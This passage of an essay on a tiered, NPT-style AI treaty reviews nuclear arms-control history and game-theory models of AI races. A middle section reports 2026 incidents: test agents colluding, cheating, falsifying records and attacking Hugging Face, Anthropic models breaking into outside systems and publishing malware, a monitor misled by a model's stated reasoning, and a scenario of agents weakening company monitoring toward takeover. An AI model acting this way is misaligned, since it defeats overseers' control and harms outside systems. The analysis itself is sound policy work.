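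Non-nuclear states have protested, but up to the 2026 conference only North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many of the others instead backed a separate Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces this second treaty partly to the court's finding that no universal ban existed. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

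### After New START

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, though Russia and the United States both said they would keep to its limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a bilateral limit on long-range weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026). In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein also mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

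According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials said Russia would observe the central limits as long as the United States did. President Trump wanted a different agreement that would include China. By August the United States and Russia were not discussing such an agreement, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026).

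Trump, Xi and Putin finally met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They called for fewer nuclear weapons (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit*, 2026) and agreed to pursue a dialogue on nuclear risks (EconoTimes, *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen*, 2026). Neither outcome limits anyone's arsenal.

China has increased its stockpile from about 250 warheads in 2013 to about 620 in January 2026, more than the total Kristensen and Norris thought it had ever produced by 2013. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. The US Defense Department has forecast that China will have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, though Kristensen and Korda expect its stockpile to remain much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

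They suggest that China is deploying a small number of warheads, alongside a new early-warning system, to strengthen its ability to strike back. If that motive also explains the wider build-up, China shares the fear that drove the superpowers in the 1970s, that too few of its weapons would survive an attack and get through missile defences. The Golden Dome, President Trump's January 2025 plan for much larger American missile defences, could make that fear worse. But Perry World House stresses that outsiders remain uncertain about China's reasons.

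The other permitted nuclear powers are mostly moving the same way. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal, and the French government has stopped publishing the arsenal's size. Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads by the mid-2020s, but in 2021 it raised its ceiling to 260. Russia may be adding to its usable stockpile. Of the five, only the United States is still slowly reducing its stockpile.

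A third large arsenal makes limits harder to agree on. Caughley suggests that the United States might want to match China and Russia combined, while each of them might insist on matching the United States. If all three did so, no number above zero would satisfy everyone. If each had 1,000 warheads, the United States would want 2,000, the other two would then want 2,000, and the United States would want 4,000. Parity helped the two superpowers agree on limits in the 1970s and 1980s, but it doesn't give three powers an equally easy place to stop.

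### Two readings of the same record

Admirers of the nuclear order point to the small number of nuclear states and the absence of nuclear war. There is fairly good evidence that the NPT helped keep the number of nuclear states small. Coe and Vaynman find a substantial effect, and the treaty offered Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan a legal status to adopt when they gave up their weapons. But the treaty was only one of several restraints on proliferation, so how much it contributed is uncertain.

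The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence about the NPT's effect. The superpowers came close to war over Cuba in 1962, before the treaty existed, and had dangerous moments after it. In 1979 a training program at the American air-defence command made computers display a large Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches that had not happened, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. These incidents involved the two largest arsenals, both of which the treaty allowed. There is only one history to judge from, and its safe outcome could owe a good deal to luck.

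As critics say, the NPT did not stop the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, but the evidence does not show that it encouraged the race. The Soviet build-up had begun well before 1968, and American work on MIRVs had also begun by then. The treaty also allowed Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons, and they did not race to catch up. The case against the NPT is that Article VI was too weak to make the superpowers stop. They limited their weapons when they saw little use in having more and could check on each other, and they made their largest cuts when their rivalry ended.

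Those conditions took years to develop. The superpowers accepted their first limits on long-range weapons four years after the NPT opened for signature, first agreed to eliminate a class of missiles after 19 years, and made most of their cuts in the 1990s. An AI treaty modelled on the NPT could leave the United States and China just as free to agree on limits later. But they might have much less time to agree, and AI might have no equivalent of the second-strike force to make further competition pointless.

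## How much danger remains when only two states race

A tiered treaty would cut the number of racers without stopping the race, so its value depends partly on how much safer a race becomes when fewer states take part. Several researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models cannot be used to estimate the odds of a real catastrophe, because nobody can measure the inputs. But they help explain why races are dangerous and which causes a tiered treaty would affect.

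### Why racers cut corners

Much later work builds on a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI, under four rules:

- Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
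- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability, μ, is small, a little extra recklessness can decide the race, but when μ is large, teams differ widely in ability and skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

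Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, and that all of them have chosen the same safety level. Each then has a 1 in n chance of winning. Now one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, se. The expected gain is εse/μ.
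3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams cut corners until the gain from cutting more equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(ne). If μ/(ne) is greater than 1, they choose complete safety. Extra racers make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so its own caution is less likely to matter, while cutting corners improves its chances as much as before.

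With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Two teams each choose 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk is 60 per cent with five teams and zero with two. The zero depends on the model's assumptions that complete safety is possible and that teams know how to achieve it, so the real risk could be higher.

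The formula multiplies the number of teams by enmity, so lowering either by the same proportion has the same effect. Among five teams, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.4 cuts the risk to 50 per cent, as would excluding three teams and leaving enmity at 1. If a treaty excluded three of five teams but enmity between the other two rose from 0.4 to 1, the risk would stay at 50 per cent.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) extend an earlier race model and point out that enmity depends on what the loser stands to lose as well as on existing hostility. States are unlikely to cut many corners on safety for a slightly better fighter jet, even against a bitter rival. A treaty that reserved frontier AI for Washington and Beijing might raise the stakes between them, because the winner would face no other frontier power. It might also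 lower enmity if working together to exclude others built some trust.

### When rivals know where they stand

Total ignorance is a poor description of AI research in 2026. Companies publish test scores, outside evaluators rank their models, and both governments can see roughly how many months separate American from Chinese developers. Armstrong and colleagues thought the description was close to accurate in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

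The paper therefore also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| What each team knows | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 80% | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own | 83% | 67% | 72% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 83% | 67% | 67% | 42% |

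These races are all more dangerous when the teams are informed than when they are ignorant, and excluding racers then reduces the risk less. At full enmity, going from five teams to two lowers the risk by 30 points if no team knows anything, but by only about 17 points if every team knows everything. Halving enmity among five well-informed teams helps as much as cutting their number to two.

Knowing everyone's capability is dangerous when two teams are close. The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity, because at that level the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its own safety to overtake. With full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.5 leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 per cent chance. When teams know only their own capability, a strong team cannot tell that a rival is close behind, and only weak teams take large risks,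 so a disaster usually requires every team to be weak. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is 33 per cent if capabilities are private and 42 per cent if they are public.

This reasoning implies one exception to the rule that fewer racers are safer. When capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make it less likely that the winner is weak and reckless. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 4.0 per cent with five teams and about 4.7 per cent with two. This small difference disappears once teams can see each other's progress.

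In the original model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a team with a lower score sometimes gets there first. They call a race decisive if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. They find that public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners improves a state's chances only slightly, and a state that learns it is far behind may stop racing.

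They illustrate this with two contests from the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Accurate information might have prevented some of that build-up. In the satellite contest, information instead sped up the race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, publicly revealed that the contest was close, and President Eisenhower, who had not made speed a priority, hurried the American satellite programme. These examples show how the mechanism could work, but they do not test it, since historians can explain both episodes in other ways.

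Much therefore depends on whether the AI race is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race is probably decisive when its participants are confident of rapid progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still openly publishing work on nuclear fission. Once the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb, it spent heavily on the project. It later tested the bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, a possibility his colleagues had found improbable. AI developers can already predict many properties of a language model from the amount of data and computation they use, which suggests a decisive race, but they cannot predict which new abilities will appear or when superintelligence will arrive, which suggests the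 opposite.

The kind of transparency matters as much as the amount. Exact scores showing that the two countries' best unreleased models were level would give each a reason to rush, while evidence that a rival was keeping an agreement would not. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, add that a theoretical model of a single race misses one benefit of information. In a contest that lasts for years, each side can deter the other from cheating by threatening to resume racing, but only if it can detect the cheating. An AI treaty could try to get this benefit without the danger by letting inspectors confirm that a training run obeyed the rules while keeping the resulting model's abilities secret.

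### A race between near-equals

Stafford and Trager also ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to stop racing by sharing technology, and they use the nuclear order as their example. The first American and Soviet drafts of the NPT banned only the spread of weapons, and countries able to build a bomb insisted on a right to civilian nuclear technology before they would join.

In the model, two states do research year after year. Discoveries come at random, and each state's research sometimes causes an accident that harms both. At some unknown point, one discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which brings a large reward to the state that finds it and a large loss to the other. The bargain works like this:

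1. The laggard stops its research.
2. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

If the leader shares its technology and the laggard stops experimenting, the leader is sure to win, the laggard still gets useful technology, and accidents become rarer because only one state is experimenting. When transformative AI matters a great deal and ordinary advances are fairly valuable, this bargain holds only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it holds at a gap of two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would stop sharing. If ordinary advances are valuable enough, the bargain fails at any gap.

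That is discouraging for a bargain between the United States and China. Chinese developers are probably close enough to hope to overtake, and China would have to concede the most important prize. They also already get some American technology through distillation and smuggled chips, so China has less reason to promise to stop in exchange for it. But the model does not specify whether a seven-month lag counts as one discovery or five, so it does not prove that a bargain is impossible.

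The bargain suits excluded states better, but they might not get it on good terms. Most are so far behind that the leaders have little to fear from them. NPT+ would compensate them with access to AI through an API, but not with the knowledge of how to build it. In the model, cash payments often fail because the gap keeps growing while the laggard stands still. Eventually the leader can stop paying without fear of a race, and a laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal. API access has a similar weakness because the owner can switch it off. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard able to race again, but a tiered treaty is meant to prevent that.

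A large gap between the two states can be more dangerous than a small one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that related work found a larger gap more dangerous when enmity was high. A desperate laggard may gamble because it has little chance of winning safely. A treaty that accepted the US and China as rough equals would therefore not necessarily make the race more dangerous than keeping China far behind would.

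The size of the possible disaster may matter more than the size of the gap. Armstrong and colleagues treat losing to a bitter enemy as no worse than a disaster, and do not consider disasters far worse than defeat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the cost of catastrophe exceed everything a state could gain by winning. Their two states either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. The outcome depends on how costly they think a catastrophe would be:

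- If they fear defeat more, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- If they fear catastrophe much more, both pause.
- In between, they may face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, in which each pauses only if it expects the other to.
- When one state is ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

A joint pause is easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is smaller or if there is doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The 15 per cent figure is a rough judgement based on surveys of researchers. The states act on their beliefs about the danger, which may be wrong.

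Tan (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. His model begins with a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to continue. If a rival's AI destroyed the world, the state that held back would be destroyed too, so holding back offers no protection, and the cost of catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision, however large it is. Tan even argues that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would be unchanged.

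Whether Tan is right depends on whether one state's restraint makes the other's AI safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it does, because a leader that is well ahead can be more cautious. If a slowdown by either country would let the other's developers take more care, the harm from a catastrophe does not cancel out. Tan and Roussel's group both see value in shrinking the prize. Tan recommends sharing the winnings and making developers liable for harm.

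Some models are pessimistic because of their assumptions. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a factor for how intense the rivalry is. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so a state that pauses alone always loses. It may describe how some officials think, but it doesn't show that pausing is against a state's interest.

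### Two states, many companies

Most of these models treat the racers as two states, but companies build frontier AI. A treaty that permitted two states could therefore leave many more than two racers. The United States has at least three leading developers, and China has several close behind them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

Suppose three companies in each country were serious contenders and two companies elsewhere might join them. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case, with full enmity, the risk with eight racers is about 88 per cent. A tiered treaty that kept the two outsiders out of the race would lower it to 83 per cent. Reducing five racers to two lowers the risk much more, from 80 to 50 per cent.

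This calculation probably overstates the danger of having several companies in one country, because it assumes the same enmity between every pair of racers. If OpenAI beat Anthropic to a breakthrough, Anthropic would lose money and prestige, but the United States would not fall under foreign domination. Six companies with an average enmity of one-third run the same risk as two governments with full enmity. Merging each country's companies into one national project would therefore not clearly make the race safer. It would reduce the number of racers but could make each fear defeat more.

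Commercial rivalry can still erode safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues note in their paper on NPT+ that after the success of ChatGPT, made by another American company, Google said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would not have removed that pressure unless it also required each government to regulate its own developers.

Governments have more power over companies than over each other. A state can break a treaty and face few consequences, while a company that breaks the law risks fines and the loss of its business. Even excluded states can fine foreign companies that operate in their markets, as some have already fined Google. A government could also require all its companies to meet the same safety standard, so that none lost ground to a domestic rival by complying, but it would worry about losing ground to foreign rivals. Rendall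 and colleagues observe that the Trump administration and other critics of AI regulation already cite that risk.

Extra racers also matter less when they have no real chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each added team is as likely to win as the others, but few excluded states have companies near the AI frontier today, so forbidding them to develop frontier AI would hardly change the present race. A tiered treaty would mainly prevent later entry, as cheaper chips and better algorithms bring frontier AI within reach of more countries. That benefit could be large, but it would come years after the treaty took effect, and the United States and China would keep racing in the meantime.

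### What the models leave out

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, which understates the danger because a company that is slightly behind can also lose control of its AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more. Each state then has less reason to be cautious, because its caution only partly protects everyone. This is a point in favour of a tiered treaty, because each laggard it takes out of the race is one fewer possible source of an accident.

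The models also leave out misuse of AI and conflict between the racers, two of the main reasons for wanting a treaty. None of their disasters comes from terrorists who steal an AI system or a government that attacks with one, and the racers never go to war or sabotage each other. The models therefore don't account for the fact that limiting AI to two states would probably reduce misuse by outsiders, or that a close race between those states might lead to war.

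In most models of AI races, any increase in safety slows development. Much safety work does slow developers down, but some of it makes AI systems more useful, because customers want systems that reliably do what they ask. If more safety work also made systems more useful, the same race would be less dangerous.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also take as given how much each state can spend and which states take part, but a real treaty could change both. Companies in the permitted states might attract investment and researchers that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, which could speed up the race even with fewer racers.

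Finally, in the single-winner models, the race ends when somebody builds the decisive system. In practice, developers build one generation of AI systems after another, and any of them could go wrong.

### The same race, ten times over

A small risk adds up if people keep taking it. Suppose that each new generation of frontier models carried some chance of catastrophe, independent of the risk from the others.

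| Risk from each generation | Total after 10 generations | Total after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 65% | 88% |
| 5% every time | 40% | 64% |
| 10% at first, then halving each time | 19% | 19% |
| 5% at first, then halving each time | 10% | 10% |

The chance of getting through several generations safely is found by multiplying the chances for each one. If each generation carries a 10 per cent risk, the chance of surviving ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent.

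If a tiered treaty halved a constant risk per generation, it would cut the total risk after ten generations from 65 to 40 per cent. The total would keep rising, though, and would reach almost 65 per cent after 20 generations, so the treaty would roughly double the time before disaster became likely. If the risk instead shrinks with each generation, most of the danger comes early and the total soon levels off.

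The treaty's main effect may be to keep later entrants out. Suppose two racing states create a 5 per cent risk per generation, and without a treaty new entrants would raise it to 10 per cent from the sixth generation on. The cumulative risk over ten generations would be 54 per cent without the treaty and 40 per cent with it.

Risk could also rise, because more capable systems may be harder to control. If the risk started at 1 per cent and grew by half with each generation, the cumulative risk would reach 73 per cent after ten generations.

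This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues say non-proliferation under NPT+ is enough for safety only if the incentive to take dangerous risks falls as the technology matures. Nuclear weapons met this condition once each superpower could be sure of striking back. AI might meet it if researchers learned to make some class of systems reliably do what their makers intended, because developers would then have little reason to build riskier systems for a modest gain in ability. If the incentive never falls, non-proliferation might still lower the danger by limiting how many countries take risks, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a catastrophe eventually.

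Racing could lose its appeal if being ahead became less valuable, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show this happening. The best scores on Epoch AI's index kept rising through 2025, so developers had not run out of improvements to make. Leads have been short, with Chinese companies typically a few months behind. Short leads reduce the reward for a single sprint, but they also mean that a company that pauses for a few months loses its place.

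Other evidence suggests that a lead could become more valuable. Stafford and Trager contrast AI with warheads because each better AI system brings new economic and military abilities. If AI also speeds up AI research enough to turn a small lead into a large one, the incentive to race will be greatest when the systems are hardest to control.

Developers have not shown that each generation is safer than the last. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in belonged to one of the world's most experienced AI companies. One incident cannot establish a trend, and developers may have learned from it. But when models can tell that they are being tested, it is harder to know whether the danger is falling.

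The incentive to race could also fall if leaders came to fear a catastrophe more than defeat. Roussel and colleagues argue that this shift has begun, citing expert statements, incidents and opinion polls. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable. But researchers and the public do not decide whether to race. Among those who do, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and President Trump still treats AI as a contest to win.

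The condition for NPT+ to be enough has therefore not been met so far. Without further limits on the two leading states, the best guide in the table is one of the rows where the risk stays constant, and the actual risk could be higher if more capable systems prove harder to control.

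## Which dangers a tiered treaty removes and which it leaves

Models of AI races mostly cover accidents, but AI could also lead to catastrophe through misuse, war, or the domination of the rest by one country or group. A tiered treaty would help most against misuse, and even there it would help only if the permitted states kept the technology to themselves.

### Misuse by people outside the permitted states

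Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that if AI enables weapons that cause large-scale destruction and have no defence, the world should probably keep AI in few hands, especially if small groups or individuals could use those weapons. A terrorist group that cannot train its own model has to steal, buy or borrow one, and each additional country with a frontier project gives it another possible source.

But people can also misuse models from companies in the permitted states. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use its Claude models for purposes including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Banning other countries from building frontier AI would not have stopped them, because they were using an American model.

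A tiered treaty could even increase this kind of misuse, because under NPT+ the excluded states would get their benefits by sending requests to the leaders' models. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for abuse and close accounts, which it cannot do once someone else has a copy. How well this works depends on the company, and nobody knows how many operations Anthropic missed.

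A treaty on frontier AI would also leave out smaller systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company that was not a frontier AI developer, used AI to search for toxic molecules and had about 40,000 candidates within hours. These were predictions, and making such a substance is a separate problem. Tiering would reduce misuse a great deal if the most dangerous abilities appeared only in frontier systems, but much less if cheap models soon acquired them.

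### Loss of control inside the leading companies

A tiered treaty would stop some reckless projects by keeping newcomers out. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But probably few of those programmes came near the frontier, and the incidents that alarmed researchers in 2026 happened at leading American companies.

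METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed independent account of the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI started a hacking test with tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they organised large joint projects to cheat on it. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which they recognised was outside their assigned tasks.

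Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check those records. They had some small-scale success in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

The inquiry's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. They did not examine a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

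In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. In July the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating they were in a simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

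The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped once it identified its target as real, but it continued in most reruns.

Other reports suggest these were not isolated cases. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

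These incidents show that wealth and experience do not prevent serious failures. Anthropic says that its testing before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

The incidents do not show that a catastrophe is close. People found the breaches and could still change the models and the environments they ran in. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to hide their actions. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos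 5. Anthropic is cautious about how far that result applies outside a simulation.

How near the Hugging Face attack came to something worse is a matter of judgement. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gives a personal view as one of the investigators. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, she writes, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She describes how the rest might happen:

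1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company.
2. They bring newer and more capable models into it and weaken the company's monitoring.
3. The company hands more and more of its work to these models, until they control the development of their own successors.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems.

In late August, Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step in her scenario within six months. One reader replied that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description of a system that was just trying very hard to complete its task. Cotra's percentage is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring such things. But her scenario takes place almost entirely inside a leading company, where a treaty that only excluded other countries would have no effect.

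The latest evidence comes from the companies' own staff. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that those models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the failures were, because the sources are anonymous and the article gives few details of the tests, but the employees have seen evidence that outsiders have not. Mills also reports that the models do not yet surpass humans in virtually every field.

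Some people at the companies and elsewhere in AI research are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. This would be a small-scale version of a tiered treaty, because it would keep the technology from outsiders without limiting what insiders build. The main objection, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, is that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic already makes heavy use of strong unreleased models, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use one for coding and for generating data.

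According to Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, companies keep building despite such fears because of commercial pressure and concern about "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). A tiered treaty would remove some possible competitors, but not the American and Chinese companies that are only months apart.

### War between the leaders

The danger of war between the United States and China depends mainly on what their AI systems can do, which a tiered treaty would not limit. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that nothing could penetrate. Either would threaten a country's ability to retaliate, which keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could defeat such systems. But fear of a disabling first strike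 could still make governments quicker to fire in a crisis. A state could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems through cyberattacks.

Self-restraint would help more here. If both countries verifiably limited their most capable systems, each would have less reason to fear a sudden shift in the balance of power or to attempt the kind of sabotage MAIM relies on.

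Exclusion could reduce the danger of war by leaving fewer pairs of AI powers to fear one another. It could also make war more likely, because seven of the nine nuclear-armed states would be in the lower tier. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated nuclear decision-making might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Russia might turn to such automation if a treaty barred it from a technology it thought could disarm it. It is therefore unclear whether tiering would make nuclear war more or less likely overall.

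### Domination by whoever wins

A tiered treaty would reduce the number of countries that could use AI to dominate the world, but it would leave the excluded states less able to resist. If one permitted state's lead kept growing, countries that had given up frontier AI would depend on the other permitted state to hold it back. On this point, a treaty with two permitted states is safer than an American monopoly, as long as the two stay close in AI capability.

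The US and China might also cooperate at everyone else's expense. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that during the later Cold War the superpowers divided the world into spheres of influence, which reduced conflict between states with nuclear technology and states without it. A similar arrangement for AI might be peaceful but still leave most countries with little say over their future.

A government could also use AI to dominate its own citizens. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) describes a dispute in which the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI had announced that it would supply its own models for use on classified networks. The company says it has many of the same worries about safety as Anthropic, but critics say its agreement leaves room for surveillance of American citizens. This is only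 a contract dispute, but it suggests that one company's refusal is a weak check on a government when a competitor is ready to take its place. Excluding other countries would not change that.

### Whether rivalry at the top spreads the technology

The expected reduction in misuse depends on the permitted states keeping frontier AI from spreading. But competition between them could give each a reason to share it, either to arm a friend against a rival or to win an ally through a sale.

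Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains the spread of nuclear weapons partly through competition among the countries that sell nuclear technology. Buyers can use this competition to get better terms and looser safeguards. The great powers try to stop this, but they are less successful when their rivalry is intense. By her count, seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. South Africa gave up its weapons in that last period.

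The pattern fits her theory, but the numbers are small and the first seven include the superpowers. Other things changed over the same period, including the arrival of the NPT.

Pakistan shows how rivalry can undermine non-proliferation. The National Security Archive (2004), which publishes declassified American documents, describes Chinese help to Pakistani projects related to nuclear weapons as early as 1977. China and Pakistan both saw India as an adversary. In 1983 State Department analysts concluded that China had helped Pakistan to produce nuclear material for weapons and possibly to design them. Some of this help seems to have reached Libya, because investigators later found Chinese-language material among the weapon designs Pakistan had supplied there. The network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan also spread nuclear weapons technology to Iran and North Korea, according to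 a later National Security Archive briefing.

The NPT did not forbid this help, because China did not join until 1992. Joining did not end the problem at once. In 1995 a Chinese firm sold Pakistan magnets used in enriching uranium, possibly without the central authorities' approval.

The United States had signed the NPT, but it tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme when it needed Pakistan's help. President Carter's administration twice cut off aid over the programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter's administration waived the sanctions indefinitely, provided that Pakistan did not test a weapon. The Reagan administration, which was supporting Afghan rebels through Pakistan, continued this policy.

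Washington knowingly overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, an American envoy told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, in July 1982 that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's efforts to obtain nuclear technology. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, describes a debate inside the US government over whether to enforce its "red lines". One arms control official said that fear of upsetting Pakistan may have led the State Department to influence the outcome of a smuggling trial. Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* reports that the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping played a key part in persuading Washington to support Pakistan despite its nuclear programme. The United States and China, both permitted nuclear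 powers, thus put their rivalry with a third, the Soviet Union, ahead of non-proliferation.

The Wilson Center groups Pakistan with Israel. From 1969 on, Washington no longer pressed Israel to join the NPT, and Israel did not announce that it had nuclear weapons. Article I of the NPT does not oblige the nuclear powers to stop a friendly country that is building a bomb without their help. An AI treaty with similar wording would have the same gap.

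AI could spread more easily than nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that many more people can afford to run an advanced model than to build one, and that determined thieves could probably steal the algorithms. Some companies, such as China's Moonshot, publish open-weight models, and by Raschka's measure the best of these trail the best proprietary models by only about three months. Anyone with enough computing power can train such a model further, and no government can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

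Excluded countries could stay a few months behind the frontier without training their own models, unless a tiered treaty stopped companies in the permitted states from publishing their most advanced models. China might resist such a rule, because giving models away is one way for companies that trail their American rivals to win users abroad.

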